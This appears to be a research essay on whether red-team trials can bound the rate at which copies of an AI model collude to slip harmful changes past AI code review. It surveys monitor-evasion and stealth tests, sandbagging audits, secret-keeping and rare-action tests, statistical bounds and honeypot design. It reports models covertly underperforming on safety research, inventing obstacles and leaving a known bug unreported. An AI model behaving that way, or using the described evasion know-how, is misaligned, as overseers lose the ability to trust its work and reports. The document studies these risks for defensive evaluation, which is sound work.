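Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic used heavily for its own coding. Anthropic assumed that the model might be able to carry out every harmful plot it considered if nobody was watching and it could retry after failing. The safety argument therefore relied on the model having limited covert capability, meaning the ability to undermine oversight intentionally without being noticed.

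The main test was SHADE-Arena. Each task gives a model a long piece of ordinary work and a harmful side task, with instructions to complete both without arousing the suspicion of a monitor, which is another model. An attempt counts as a stealth success if the model finishes the side task and the monitor's suspicion score stays below a threshold. SHADE-Arena therefore measures whether a model can carry out a harmful plan undetected, an ability that every route to collusion requires. It doesn't measure coordination, because no second copy takes part.

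On runs with long written reasoning, stealth success rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The earlier models revealed the side task by mentioning it in their reasoning, which the monitor could read. Mythos Preview sometimes reasoned only about the main task.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports a stealth rate of roughly 4–5%. Anthropic tried to raise this rate by optimising the prompt, without much effect, and a variant more willing to comply with harmful requests did slightly worse. The system card concluded that the rate was close to the most that prompting could achieve. Later system cards report the results of a more intensive search.

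| Report | Model and prompt | Monitor | Stealth success, reasoning visible | Stealth success, reasoning hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4–5% | 15.5% (figure from June report) |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5, standard prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Near 0% | 14.4% |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5, optimised prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.2% | Not reported |
| September 2026 | Mythos Preview, best prompt found | Claude Opus 4.8 | 16–17% | Slightly above 25% |
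| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1, best prompt found | Claude Opus 4.8 | 16–17% | About 25% |

The September figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1. Mythos Preview had not changed since April, but its measured stealth rate had more than tripled. Prompts may not explain the whole increase, because the monitor had also changed. Anthropic called the new monitor an upgrade, but it could have flagged less in these particular transcripts. Anthropic also reported the best result from several prompts, which tends to favour lucky runs. Still, April's estimate of the ceiling now looks much too low.

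The increase also matters for deterrence. If the overseers catch every failed attempt, a 3.8% chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile only when the loss from being caught is less than about one twenty-fifth of the gain from succeeding. At 16%, the loss can be up to about a fifth of the gain. A safety case that relied on deterrence in April would have understated the expected value of sabotage.

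Elicitation can change which model looks more dangerous. With the standard prompt, Mythos 5 appeared far less stealthy than Mythos Preview, but the UK AI Security Institute found the opposite in its own sabotage tests. Against a weak monitor that looked only at actions, Mythos 5 completed more than 60% of the harmful side tasks, and the monitor did little better than chance at telling sabotage from honest work. A stronger monitor did substantially better but still missed some cases.

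By September, the models also depended less on visible reasoning. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, using its best prompt, did about equally well on SHADE-Arena with extended reasoning switched off or set to maximum, and wrote very little reasoning even at maximum. On LinuxArena, a test closer to Anthropic's real use, its stealth success rate was 22% without extended reasoning and 13% with it. Most attempts still failed or were visible to the monitor, so these results don't show reliable sabotage. But a safety case that assumes a plot needs a long written plan would also have to rule out plots that need less written planning.

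### Why not train the model to evade the monitor?

Anthropic did no task-specific fine-tuning for the April stealth tests. It conceded that it therefore could not rule out sandbagging, especially since Mythos Preview could probably tell that the tasks were tests.

Anthropic expected that training the model against the monitor, by rewarding it whenever it finished the side task unnoticed, would produce unrealistically high scores. Over thousands of attempts, the model would learn which actions that monitor overlooks and which words in its reasoning trigger an alarm. A model in ordinary use would not have learned this, so the test would partly measure an ability that the training had added.

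This objection is a fair one to treating the trained model's score as an estimate of what the deployed model can do, but it is a weaker reason not to run the experiment, because an argument for inability can still hold if the test overestimates the model's ability. If the model still failed after practising against the monitor, that would be strong evidence of inability. If it succeeded, the developer would have to work out whether the training had revealed an ability or taught one. The speed of learning would be a clue, since an ability that appears after a few demonstrations, as in Roger's experiment, was probably there already, whereas one that takes thousands of rounds of feedback may be new.

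For the same reason, training two copies to collude doesn't always disprove the claim that the deployed copies can't. It does if the training only brought out an ability the copies already had. A developer who wants to dismiss successful collusion as a product of the training should say beforehand how much training would count as teaching a new ability.

Anthropic suggested a more realistic test, in which the developer trains a hidden goal into the model and then watches it do ordinary work, with no instructions about a side task in the prompt. This would look less like a test to the model. It would also correct a bias in the existing tests, which may understate how well models can hide things, because a secret written in the prompt may be harder to avoid mentioning than one held only in the weights.

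For the two copies, this would mean training the model to pursue a shared aim, such as getting a certain harmless kind of change into the product, without training either copy to signal. The developer could then see whether the copies work out how to signal on their own.

### Can models keep a secret and choose their moment?

In a separate test of secret-keeping, Anthropic gave a model a password and told it never to reveal the password, even in its reasoning. An investigator model then tried to extract it over a long conversation. In April, with 50 conversations per model, no model kept the password reliably over many turns, and Claude Opus 4.6 did better than the newer Mythos Preview.

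A more capable model that does worse might be sandbagging. Anthropic thought this unlikely because Mythos Preview did about as well as the others, or slightly better, in most situations. It struggled mainly when the investigator had written the beginning of its reply, a weakness it shared with Claude Opus 4.5. A model pretending to be bad at keeping secrets would probably not have failed in such a specific way. In June, Anthropic repeated the test with 150 conversations per model and Mythos Preview as the investigator. Mythos 5 was among the three best, but still not reliable.

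These failures help a developer who questions reviewer copies at length about the work they approved. They help much less if nobody asks, because a reviewer copy's session normally ends once it gives a verdict.

A colluding copy could also avoid detection by acting very rarely. Anthropic asked models to take a harmless action, such as using a certain variable name, in 1% of cases. It sampled each model 4,000 times in each of five settings, so a model that acted at exactly the requested rate would do so about 40 times in each. The prompt contained a random identifier in one setting and a procedure for making a random choice in another. The other three settings offered less help or none.

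| Times the model acted, out of 4,000 | Random identifier in prompt | Procedure supplied | Each of the other three settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 | 14 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 22 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2 | 18 | 0 |

With a random identifier, models often worked out a valid rule and then abandoned it when it required them to act. Anthropic calls this "yes-aversion". Mythos Preview did it more than the others, and Anthropic read many of the transcripts and found no signs of deliberate failure. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 followed the same overall pattern, including the zeros.

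Models that act zero times when asked to act 40 times are clearly bad at this task, but they could still act at much lower rates. A model that acts once in 10,000 opportunities has about a 67% chance of never acting in 4,000 samples. At 95% confidence, zero actions in 4,000 samples shows only that the rate is below about 0.075%. Anthropic made the related point in September that a model that acts less often than it intends is harder to catch in a test of fixed size.

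Two copies may not need randomness to collude. They could act only on changes with some uncommon feature that both notice, and being predictable would help them do this. When Mythos Preview had to invent its own source of randomness, it usually ended up with 73, 47, 7 or 42. This habit makes its choices less random, but it also makes two copies more likely to choose the same number.

The third possibility is that the model acts only when success looks likely. Anthropic told Mythos Preview to attempt the side task only if it was confident of going unnoticed. With the most effective prompt, it attempted only one SHADE-Arena task and succeeded about 35% of the time. On Minimal-LinuxBench, a test based on more realistic software work, the same prompt also led it to make fewer attempts, but it picked the wrong tasks and its success rate per attempt fell. The 35% could be a coincidence, as Anthropic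 acknowledged, or good opportunities may be easier to recognise in SHADE-Arena. Anthropic had developed the prompts on SHADE-Arena, so the model's failure on Minimal-LinuxBench may be due as much to the prompts as to the model itself.

### Would the written reasoning reveal a model holding back?

If a model has to think through how to fail convincingly, someone reading its reasoning might notice. Anthropic relied partly on this in April, when it argued that Mythos Preview probably could not underperform by just the right amount without leaving some sign in the transcripts. It also pointed out that stealth scores had improved plausibly from one model generation to the next. The second argument has looked weaker since June, when Mythos 5 scored near zero with the standard prompt and 9.2% with a better one.

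Anthropic also searched directly for sandbagging. For Mythos Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities, and a researcher reviewed the 20 it flagged. One showed possible sandbagging. Mythos Preview had found several ways to cheat on a machine-learning task, and it chose one that gave a less accurate answer because a perfect answer would look suspicious. This explanation appeared openly in its reasoning. Anthropic didn't consider it a central example of sandbagging, since the lower accuracy was meant to hide the cheating rather than make the model appear less capable.

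An audit like this finds the cases in which the model writes down what it is doing, but in a case OpenAI reported in November 2026, the model mostly did not. Staff had noticed that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, abandoned working solutions on safety research and reported obstacles that didn't exist. According to OpenAI's report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the reasoning in most of these sessions contained no obvious decision to underperform. OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

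To measure the effect, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, researchers changed only names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and about 16% in the capability version. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

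OpenAI then removed different kinds of runs to see what would make the gap disappear.

| Runs included | Gap between the two versions |
|---|---|
| All | 6 percentage points |
| Without open refusals | 5 points |
| Also without runs whose reasoning stated an intention to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also without runs whose reasoning contained any ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

Searching the reasoning for a decision to hold back would therefore have missed most of the effect, while a search for ethical doubt would have caught much more of it. The last row doesn't prove that doubt caused the gap, though, because removing those runs may also have changed the mix of tasks. Searching for doubt would also raise many alarms, since 7.9% of reasoning in OpenAI's records of real safety work contained it, but only 0.25% contained an explicit decision to help less without telling the user.

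OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to disguise its abilities or influence decisions about its release. It thought excessive caution was the simplest explanation, and telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. But the motive makes little difference to someone interpreting a failed test. A model that quietly does less because a task seems unethical produces the same misleading score as one that underperforms to look harmless. Copies asked to deceive their overseers in a test seem very likely to see the task as unethical.

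More training didn't fix the problem either. The gap grew from almost zero to 6 points during Astra's reinforcement learning.

Models that help run the tests can also hold back. Developers now use models to write test code and search for better prompts, so a model that covertly underperforms on safety research could weaken the elicitation of another model's abilities. IT之家 reports that one OpenAI researcher who used Astra to study sabotage by models made no progress for days, then advanced quickly after switching to another model. In a separate experiment on training models to evade monitors, Astra noticed a bug but didn't fix it or tell the researchers, because a fix might have helped the work continue.

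Models have also become better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra followed instructions to change its reasoning in 60.9% of cases when the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning. Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra could hide deliberate underperformance in tests that pushed it to evade oversight, although OpenAI found no evidence that it withheld information from its ordinary reasoning. Bensinger's *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (2026) reports that Astra could not yet consistently disguise its methods on harder problems.

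That limit may not last. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that its November model evades monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, also by thezvi, reports that Anthropic saw stronger covert capabilities in its November model, Claude Mythos 5.2, but not strong enough to invalidate the company's safety arguments.

Developers could also make the reasoning less informative by accident. Anthropic disclosed an error in the training of Mythos Preview that exposed some of the model's reasoning to the reward code, and the worry is that this had such an effect. Training copies against a monitor that reads their reasoning could do the same, which is another reason to keep any model trained that way out of real use.

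A developer can borrow OpenAI's paired design to look for reluctance without relying on the reasoning. The developer would give two copies the same coordination problem twice, once as a harmless game and once as an attempt to get a forbidden change through review, with equally difficult signals in both. A much higher score in the game would suggest that the copies were holding back in the other version. For example, copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well in the word game, so if they failed at a code-review version that was no harder, the developer should suspect reluctance before inability. Equal scores would be less conclusive, because the copies might recognise both versions as tests and hold back in both.

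## How much confidence do red-team trials without collusion give?

Suppose the developer has ruled out sandbagging, so a failed trial means that the copies tried to collude and couldn't. A red team gives them 3,000 opportunities, and they never get a harmful change through. This result only puts an upper limit on their success rate, which could still be above zero. The limit depends on the number of trials and how similar the trials are to each other.

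### From clean trials to an upper bound

Assume that every trial has the same chance *p* of ending in collusion and that no trial affects another. The chance that all *n* trials are clean is then (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any rate at which a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate that survives is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large *n* this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. At 95% confidence, 59 clean trials support a rate below 5%, 299 support a rate below 1%, and 2,995 support a rate below 0.1%. A reviewer copy that flagged all 5,000 planted changes would have a rate below 0.06%, within the developer's limit of 1 in 1,000.

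The 95% describes the testing procedure rather than the model. If 20 developers each ran 2,995 trials on a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of colluding in each trial, about one of them would see no collusion by luck.

A few cases of collusion do not make the result useless. The exact bound, named after Clopper and Pearson, is the rate at which *k* or fewer cases in *n* trials would have a 5% chance:

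Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05,

where the sum runs from *i* = 0 to *k*, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* trials out of *n*. With no cases, this reduces to the first formula. One case in 2,995 trials raises the bound from 0.10% to 0.16%, and two raise it to 0.21%. To get back to the original bound, the developer needs more trials.

| Cases of collusion seen | Trials needed for a rate below 5% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
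|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |

The developer has to choose a row before testing. If it plans 2,995 trials, sees one case of collusion and then extends the test to 4,742, it has given itself two chances to pass, and a model right at the limit would pass more than 5% of the time. If the developer retrains the model after a failure, it has to restart the count. For ordinary programs, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in the repair seems to be another long run without failures.

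A rate below 0.1% also allows up to 1,000 cases of collusion over a million real opportunities. Each opportunity is a harmful change, so most companies would take a long time to reach a million, but a single case may be enough to do serious damage. At a rate of exactly 0.1%, the chance of at least one case passes 50% after 693 opportunities. Supporting an expected total of less than one case in a million opportunities would take about 3 million clean trials.

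### Many trials from few scenarios

To run 3,000 trials, a red team would probably write 30 scenarios, each with its own codebase and harmful change, and run each one 100 times. If the copies cannot collude in a scenario, the other 99 runs mostly repeat the first result.

Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size. If each scenario has *m* trials and the correlation between trials of the same scenario is *r*, then *n* trials are worth roughly

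n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. With *r* at 0.2, the 3,000 trials are worth 3,000 / 20.8, or about 144. They support a rate below about 2%, which is 20 times the developer's limit.

A simple case shows where the 2% comes from. Suppose the copies can collude in only some scenarios, and in those they succeed one time in five. A hundred runs of such a scenario would almost certainly reveal the collusion, so the red team can be almost certain that none of its 30 scenarios allows it. But 30 clean scenarios only support the claim that fewer than 9.5% of all scenarios allow collusion, and a fifth of 9.5% is 1.9%. Running each scenario 1,000 times would barely lower that figure. Spreading the original 3,000 trials over 300 scenarios would lower it to about 0.3%.

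The developer can't measure *r* from trials without collusion, because they all have the same outcome. It could estimate *r* from a related event that does happen, such as the reviewer copy missing a flaw by mistake, but collusion may cluster differently.

There is good evidence that rare failures of language models cluster. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to make roughly 100,000 versions of each. On one problem about coloured balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, came from versions in which 2/7 of the balls were blue. Two other models had problems on which a single value accounted for 81% and 86% of failures. A tester who never used 2/7 would have missed most of gpt-oss-20b's failures on that problem, however many trials they ran.

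The wording of a request can also affect how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues had a language model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the most effective rewording raised the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

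Repeating a scenario still has some use, because a failure can also be rare within one scenario. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. A red team therefore needs many scenarios and many runs of at least some of them.

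### The average strategy and the best one

So far *p* has been an average over the strategies the red team tried, but a copy trying to collude would not pick its strategy at random.

Suppose the author copy could use any of 100 strategies, of which 99 never work and one works half the time. If each trial used a strategy chosen at random, 0.5% of trials would show collusion, but a copy that knew which strategy worked would succeed 50% of the time. The developer therefore needs a bound on the best strategy's success rate, which takes far more trials. If the red team spreads 3,000 clean trials evenly over the 100 strategies, each gets 30, which only supports a bound of 9.5%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take 2,995 clean trials of each strategy, or almost 300,000 in total.

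This may be too pessimistic, since a model might not know its best strategy. Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, chose its opportunities badly in one of Anthropic's two tests. But a developer that relies on such poor judgement has to test for it separately.

In practice, red teams search for strategies that work instead of sampling strategies at random, so their results are hard to convert into failure rates. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that finding an input that causes a failure does not establish how often the failure happens. A search that finds nothing does not establish this either. Three thousand attempts by inventive people are probably better evidence than 3,000 random ones, but the 3/n formula does not apply to them because nobody knows what population of attempts they represent.

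### How many strategies did the red team miss?

All of these bounds leave out strategies that nobody tried. Software testers have a way to estimate something close to this. It comes from fuzzing, in which a tool bombards a program with automatically generated inputs until something breaks. *STADS* (2018) compares this to ecology, where a biologist who has caught a certain number of species wants to know how many are still out there. The method uses an estimator that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking the Enigma codes. If *f₁* is the number of species seen exactly once in *n* samples, the chance that the next sample is a new species is approximately

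U = f₁ / n.

If a biologist has seen many species only once, he could easily have missed them, so he has probably missed others. Similarly, suppose a red team makes 1,000 attempts at collusion using 40 different strategies, 12 of which appear only once. The chance that the next attempt uses a new strategy is about 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%.

According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), this figure is also an upper bound on the chance that the next test exposes an error, provided that no test so far has exposed one. All the known species are then harmless, so an error would have to come from a new one. This reasoning fails for collusion because a strategy that failed three times may succeed on the fourth attempt, so the developer has to add the remaining risk from the known strategies to the figure.

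*U* has three worse problems. First, it depends on which attempts count as the same strategy. If every attempt counts as its own strategy, *U* is 100%, and if the red team groups them all into "hidden signal" and "no signal", *U* is zero. Second, the estimator assumes independent samples, but people on a red team read each other's notes and try not to repeat themselves. Third, *U* only covers what this red team would try next. A strategy that would never occur to its members adds nothing to *U*, even if it is the first one that would occur to the model.

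The estimate is also too imprecise to support the developer's claim. *STADS* cites a proof that the estimator's mean squared error is below 1/n, where n is the number of attempts. For 1,000 attempts, this limits the typical error to about 3 percentage points, more than twice the estimate of 1.2%. The estimator often does better in practice, but guaranteeing a typical error of at most 0.1 points would take a million attempts.

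*U* is still useful as a warning. If a fifth of the latest attempts used new strategies, the list is incomplete and the red team should keep searching. The red team could also ask copies of the model for strategies, though the copies might not answer honestly.

### What safety engineers concluded

Aviation engineers ran into the limits of testing decades ago, when regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how much testing it would take to show that software meets such a standard. If the software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the expected wait for a single failure is about 1.1 million years with one system on test, or 114 years with 10,000 systems running at once.

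Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the testing enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as programmers removed the first bugs. They calculated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Testing had taken 22 times the average time between failures when that average reached 289 time units, and 70 times the average when it reached 1,054. Testers find the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining ones rarely cause any. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

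A developer that patches collusion strategies as its red team finds them should expect something similar. Its task is also harder, because a colluding model would look for the strategies that remain unpatched.

Code review is easier to test than flight control in one respect. A flight computer may handle ten inputs a second, and its target applies to hours of continuous operation. The developer's target applies to each harmful change, and the developer can run thousands of reviews in parallel. Testing can therefore support a target of one in 1,000 if the trials are varied enough. It becomes much harder when the safety case requires a far smaller number, such as the one-in-ten-million yearly limit that Buhl and colleagues used in their sketch.

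Multiplying failure rates to reach such numbers can greatly understate how often safeguards fail together. In Butler and Finelli's example, three versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure, so the testers might conclude that the versions fail independently. That would imply a joint failure about once in 3 billion hours, which understates the true rate by a factor of about 300. A developer makes the same mistake if it pairs the reviewer copy with a second safeguard, sees no case that gets past both, and multiplies the two failure rates.

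The engineers mostly responded by requiring less of the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite a British nuclear guideline that forbids assuming safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so the plant needs other protection as well. Civil aviation kept its very demanding targets for aircraft, but its guidance set no numerical limit for software errors because no method of estimating them was trustworthy enough. Littlewood and Strigini are uneasy about this because it replaces an unverifiable requirement with good practice that falls far short of it. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, still recommends probabilistic testing while acknowledging how hard it is to show ultra-high reliability that way.

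### Can prior knowledge replace missing trials?

Bayesian statistics lets the developer combine what it believed before the trials with their results, and Littlewood and Strigini prefer it for this reason. But it doesn't solve the problem. They show that after a period without failures, an observer who had no opinion beforehand should give even odds that the next failure-free period will last as long. So after 3,000 clean trials, this observer should give a 50% chance that the next 3,000 opportunities are also clean, and a 0.3% chance that the next million are.

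The answer changes completely if the developer thought beforehand that the copies might be unable to collude at all.

| Belief before the trials | Chance, after 3,000 clean trials, that the next million opportunities are clean |
|---|---|
| Every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely | 0.3% |
| 50% that the copies cannot collude; otherwise every rate is equally likely | 99.97% |
| 50% that the copies cannot collude; otherwise they do it once in 10,000 opportunities | 57% |

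Every row uses the same trials. In the second row they look like overwhelming evidence for "cannot" because the only alternative is a model that would probably collude often, and 3,000 clean trials rule that out. In the third row the alternative is a model that colludes rarely, which would have produced a clean result 74% of the time anyway. The third row seems more relevant to a model that chooses when to collude. A developer that reports a Bayesian figure should therefore also report how it changes under an assumption like the third row's.

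Prior beliefs can come from evidence, such as earlier models that never colluded. Littlewood and Strigini consider this kind of argument for software development methods. If a method has worked *n* times out of *n*, and the observer had no opinion beforehand, the chance that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By the same formula, five earlier models that never colluded would give a 6/7 chance, or about 86%, that the next one won't either. Littlewood and Strigini think even this formula is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones. They also found that a modest test can support a very low failure rate only if the observer essentially believed in that rate already.

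Any such figure also applies only to a particular mix of work. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability using an "operational profile", which gives the probability of each task in real use. If the mix of changes in a test differs from the company's real mix, the test does not measure the reliability of the company's deployment.

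### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

More recent methods get more information from each trial by using the probability a language model assigns to each possible answer, where a trial normally yields only a yes or a no. For example, two reviewer copies may both flag a harmful change, which gives the same yes-or-no result, even though one had a 1% chance of passing it and the other had a one-in-a-billion chance.

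Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict failures in a deployment much larger than the test. For each test prompt, they measure the probability *p* that the model misbehaves. They convert each *p* into a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest. They then fit a line to these ten scores and extend it to the number of prompts expected in deployment, because scores in the extreme tail tend to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts.

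In code review, suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 harmful changes have at least a 0.01% chance of passing, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least a 0.1% chance. The line would then predict a 0.56% chance for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 and about 2% for the riskiest 1 in 100,000. The developer would get these predictions from 1,000 changes, perhaps without the reviewer copy having passed any of them. The calculation is easiest when the reviewer copy answers at once, because the developer can read the probability of "pass" directly. If the copy reasons first, the developer has to sample many times.

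Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of just the highest, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. They also tried multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own weights elsewhere. The average error on these questions was 5 percentage points, but it was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one.

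These results are encouraging, but a factor of ten is the difference between meeting the developer's limit and missing it badly. Jones and colleagues also forecast no more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and they drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source.

#### Sampling from a worse model

Another approach makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, and sample from this altered version. They weight each harmful answer by how much likelier or less likely the original model was to give it:

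estimated rate = average of h × (p_original / p_altered),

where *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. With 500 samples they could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000, and they generally needed 10–20 times fewer samples than plain repetition. A developer could do much the same with copies it has trained to collude, and ask how often the untrained copies would have written the same things.

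The method fails if the altered model misbehaves in different ways from the original, because the samples miss the failures that matter. Yang and colleagues try to prevent this by adjusting the model's weights gradually and watching for signs that the estimate is becoming unstable. They tested the method on events as rare as one in a billion, whose true probabilities they had worked out independently. For events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of the estimates from GPT-2 Small were, on average, within 1.2 orders of magnitude of the true probability, or a factor of about 16. That is impressive for 128 samples per estimate, not counting the computation needed to adjust the weights. But GPT-2 Small is a tiny model from 2019, and the events were things like certain words appearing.

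Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that some methods for estimating the probability of a very rare event return exactly zero when they find no examples of it. A developer could easily mistake that zero for evidence of safety. Parulekar and Liu recommend choosing a method according to whether overestimating or underestimating the probability would be worse. For a safety case, a method that tends to overestimate is probably the better choice, even if it is less accurate on average.

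*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate the probability of rare behaviour without access to the model's weights. The method splits a rare event into stages and concentrates testing on the prompts that get furthest. Four successive stages with a one-in-ten chance each, for example, give a probability of 1 in 10,000. This worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations, but the behaviour measured was writing far too much. Length comes in degrees, so it is possible to measure which prompts come closer to producing that behaviour, whereas collusion may have no such intermediate stages. Eshra and colleagues also warn that their figures depend on the artificial prompts they used and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

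#### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tested forecasts of its models' behaviour against how they later behaved. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the new model write it instead. Graders then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers ran the same graders on real traffic.

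When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the cases that allowed a comparison with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, the simulation was right 92% of the time and those tests 54%. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. However, assuming that nothing would change from the previous model did about as well overall, because many rates hardly moved. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a form of reward hacking that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, but the real rate was 35.2. The researchers blame this error on differences between the simulated and real environments, which they think engineers can fix.

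Of these methods, this one most closely resembles real use, but it does not detect very rare events. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, roughly what 3/n gives for 100,000 conversations. OpenAI presents the method as a supplement to red-teaming. For code review, the developer would replay its own past changes, which would be a realistic mix of work but include very few harmful changes.

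None of these researchers tried to forecast collusion, which differs from what they measured. One difference is that collusion is meant to be hidden, and a trial can count only behaviour that someone recognises. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that a capable misaligned model could behave harmfully without their judge noticing, and colluding copies would be trying to do that. This matters less in planted trials because the red team knows which changes are harmful, but the model may then recognise the trial as a test.

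The second difference is that collusion may produce no near misses. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues work because risk rises gradually from one prompt to the next, so the near misses in a small test give some indication of the failures in a large deployment. But a reviewer copy might pass a harmful change only when the change carries a certain mark. Its chance of passing any unmarked harmful change could then be one in a billion, and a line through the ten highest scores would predict almost no risk from the marked ones.

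## What if the model can tell planted tests from real work?

In most of the trials discussed so far, the copies are told to collude. A honeypot tests whether a copy would collude unprompted. In the code-review example, the reviewer copy finds apparent misconduct by another copy during its ordinary work and could let it pass.

Suppose the planted change quietly switches off part of the company's monitoring software, under a description that calls it a tidy-up. The reviewer copy's verdict tells the developer something about collusion only if:

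- the reviewer copy can see the flaw, which the developer can check by asking fresh copies about it directly;
- the reviewer copy has reason to think that a copy wrote the change;
- a copy really did write it, since a reviewer copy that passes only changes with a certain mark will flag anything a person wrote;
- passing the change looks safe, with no sign that a person will read it afterwards;
- nothing in the instructions mentions collusion or hints at the right answer.

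To get such a change, the developer can tell an author copy to slip something forbidden past review and let it choose how. Anthropic has run a few small honeypots of this kind, but it mostly tests its models in a broader automated audit. An investigator model puts the model under study into thousands of simulated situations, and a judge model scores its behaviour. The investigator also plays any other agents in the scene. Anthropic lists this as a blind spot because the investigator may not reproduce how several models behave together.

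Each honeypot also needs a control, because a reviewer copy that is careless with everyone's code is not colluding. The developer can show the reviewer the same change twice, attributed once to a copy and once to another company's model. Anthropic runs a similar test in which Claude grades transcripts of bad behaviour and only the stated author varies. In September 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 was 0.1 points out of 10 more lenient when told that the author was Claude, the first clear bias of this kind since Claude Opus 4.7. Such a small average can hide rare, large increases in score. A grader that scored 99 transcripts fairly and raised the hundredth by ten points would also be 0.1 points more lenient on average, and one knowing pass in 100 is ten times the developer's limit.

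A test that meets all these requirements is hard to make believable. If the misconduct is subtle, a model that passes it may have made an honest mistake, but blatant misconduct looks planted. Anthropic says that a scenario in which a model discovers other models "blatantly scheming", for example, would seem implausible however realistically the developer staged it.

### The penalty for being recognised

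A clean result means what it appears to mean only if the model cannot distinguish the honeypot from a real opportunity. Let *a* be the probability that the model takes a test for real work, and *c* the chance that it colludes when it believes an opportunity is real. Assume the worst, that it never colludes when it suspects a test. Each test then ends in collusion with probability a × c. By the 3/n rule, *n* clean tests support the claim that a × c is below 3/n, so

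c < 3 / (n × a).

| Chance that the model takes a test for real work (*a*) | Limit on *c* from 3,000 clean tests | Clean tests needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 15,000 |
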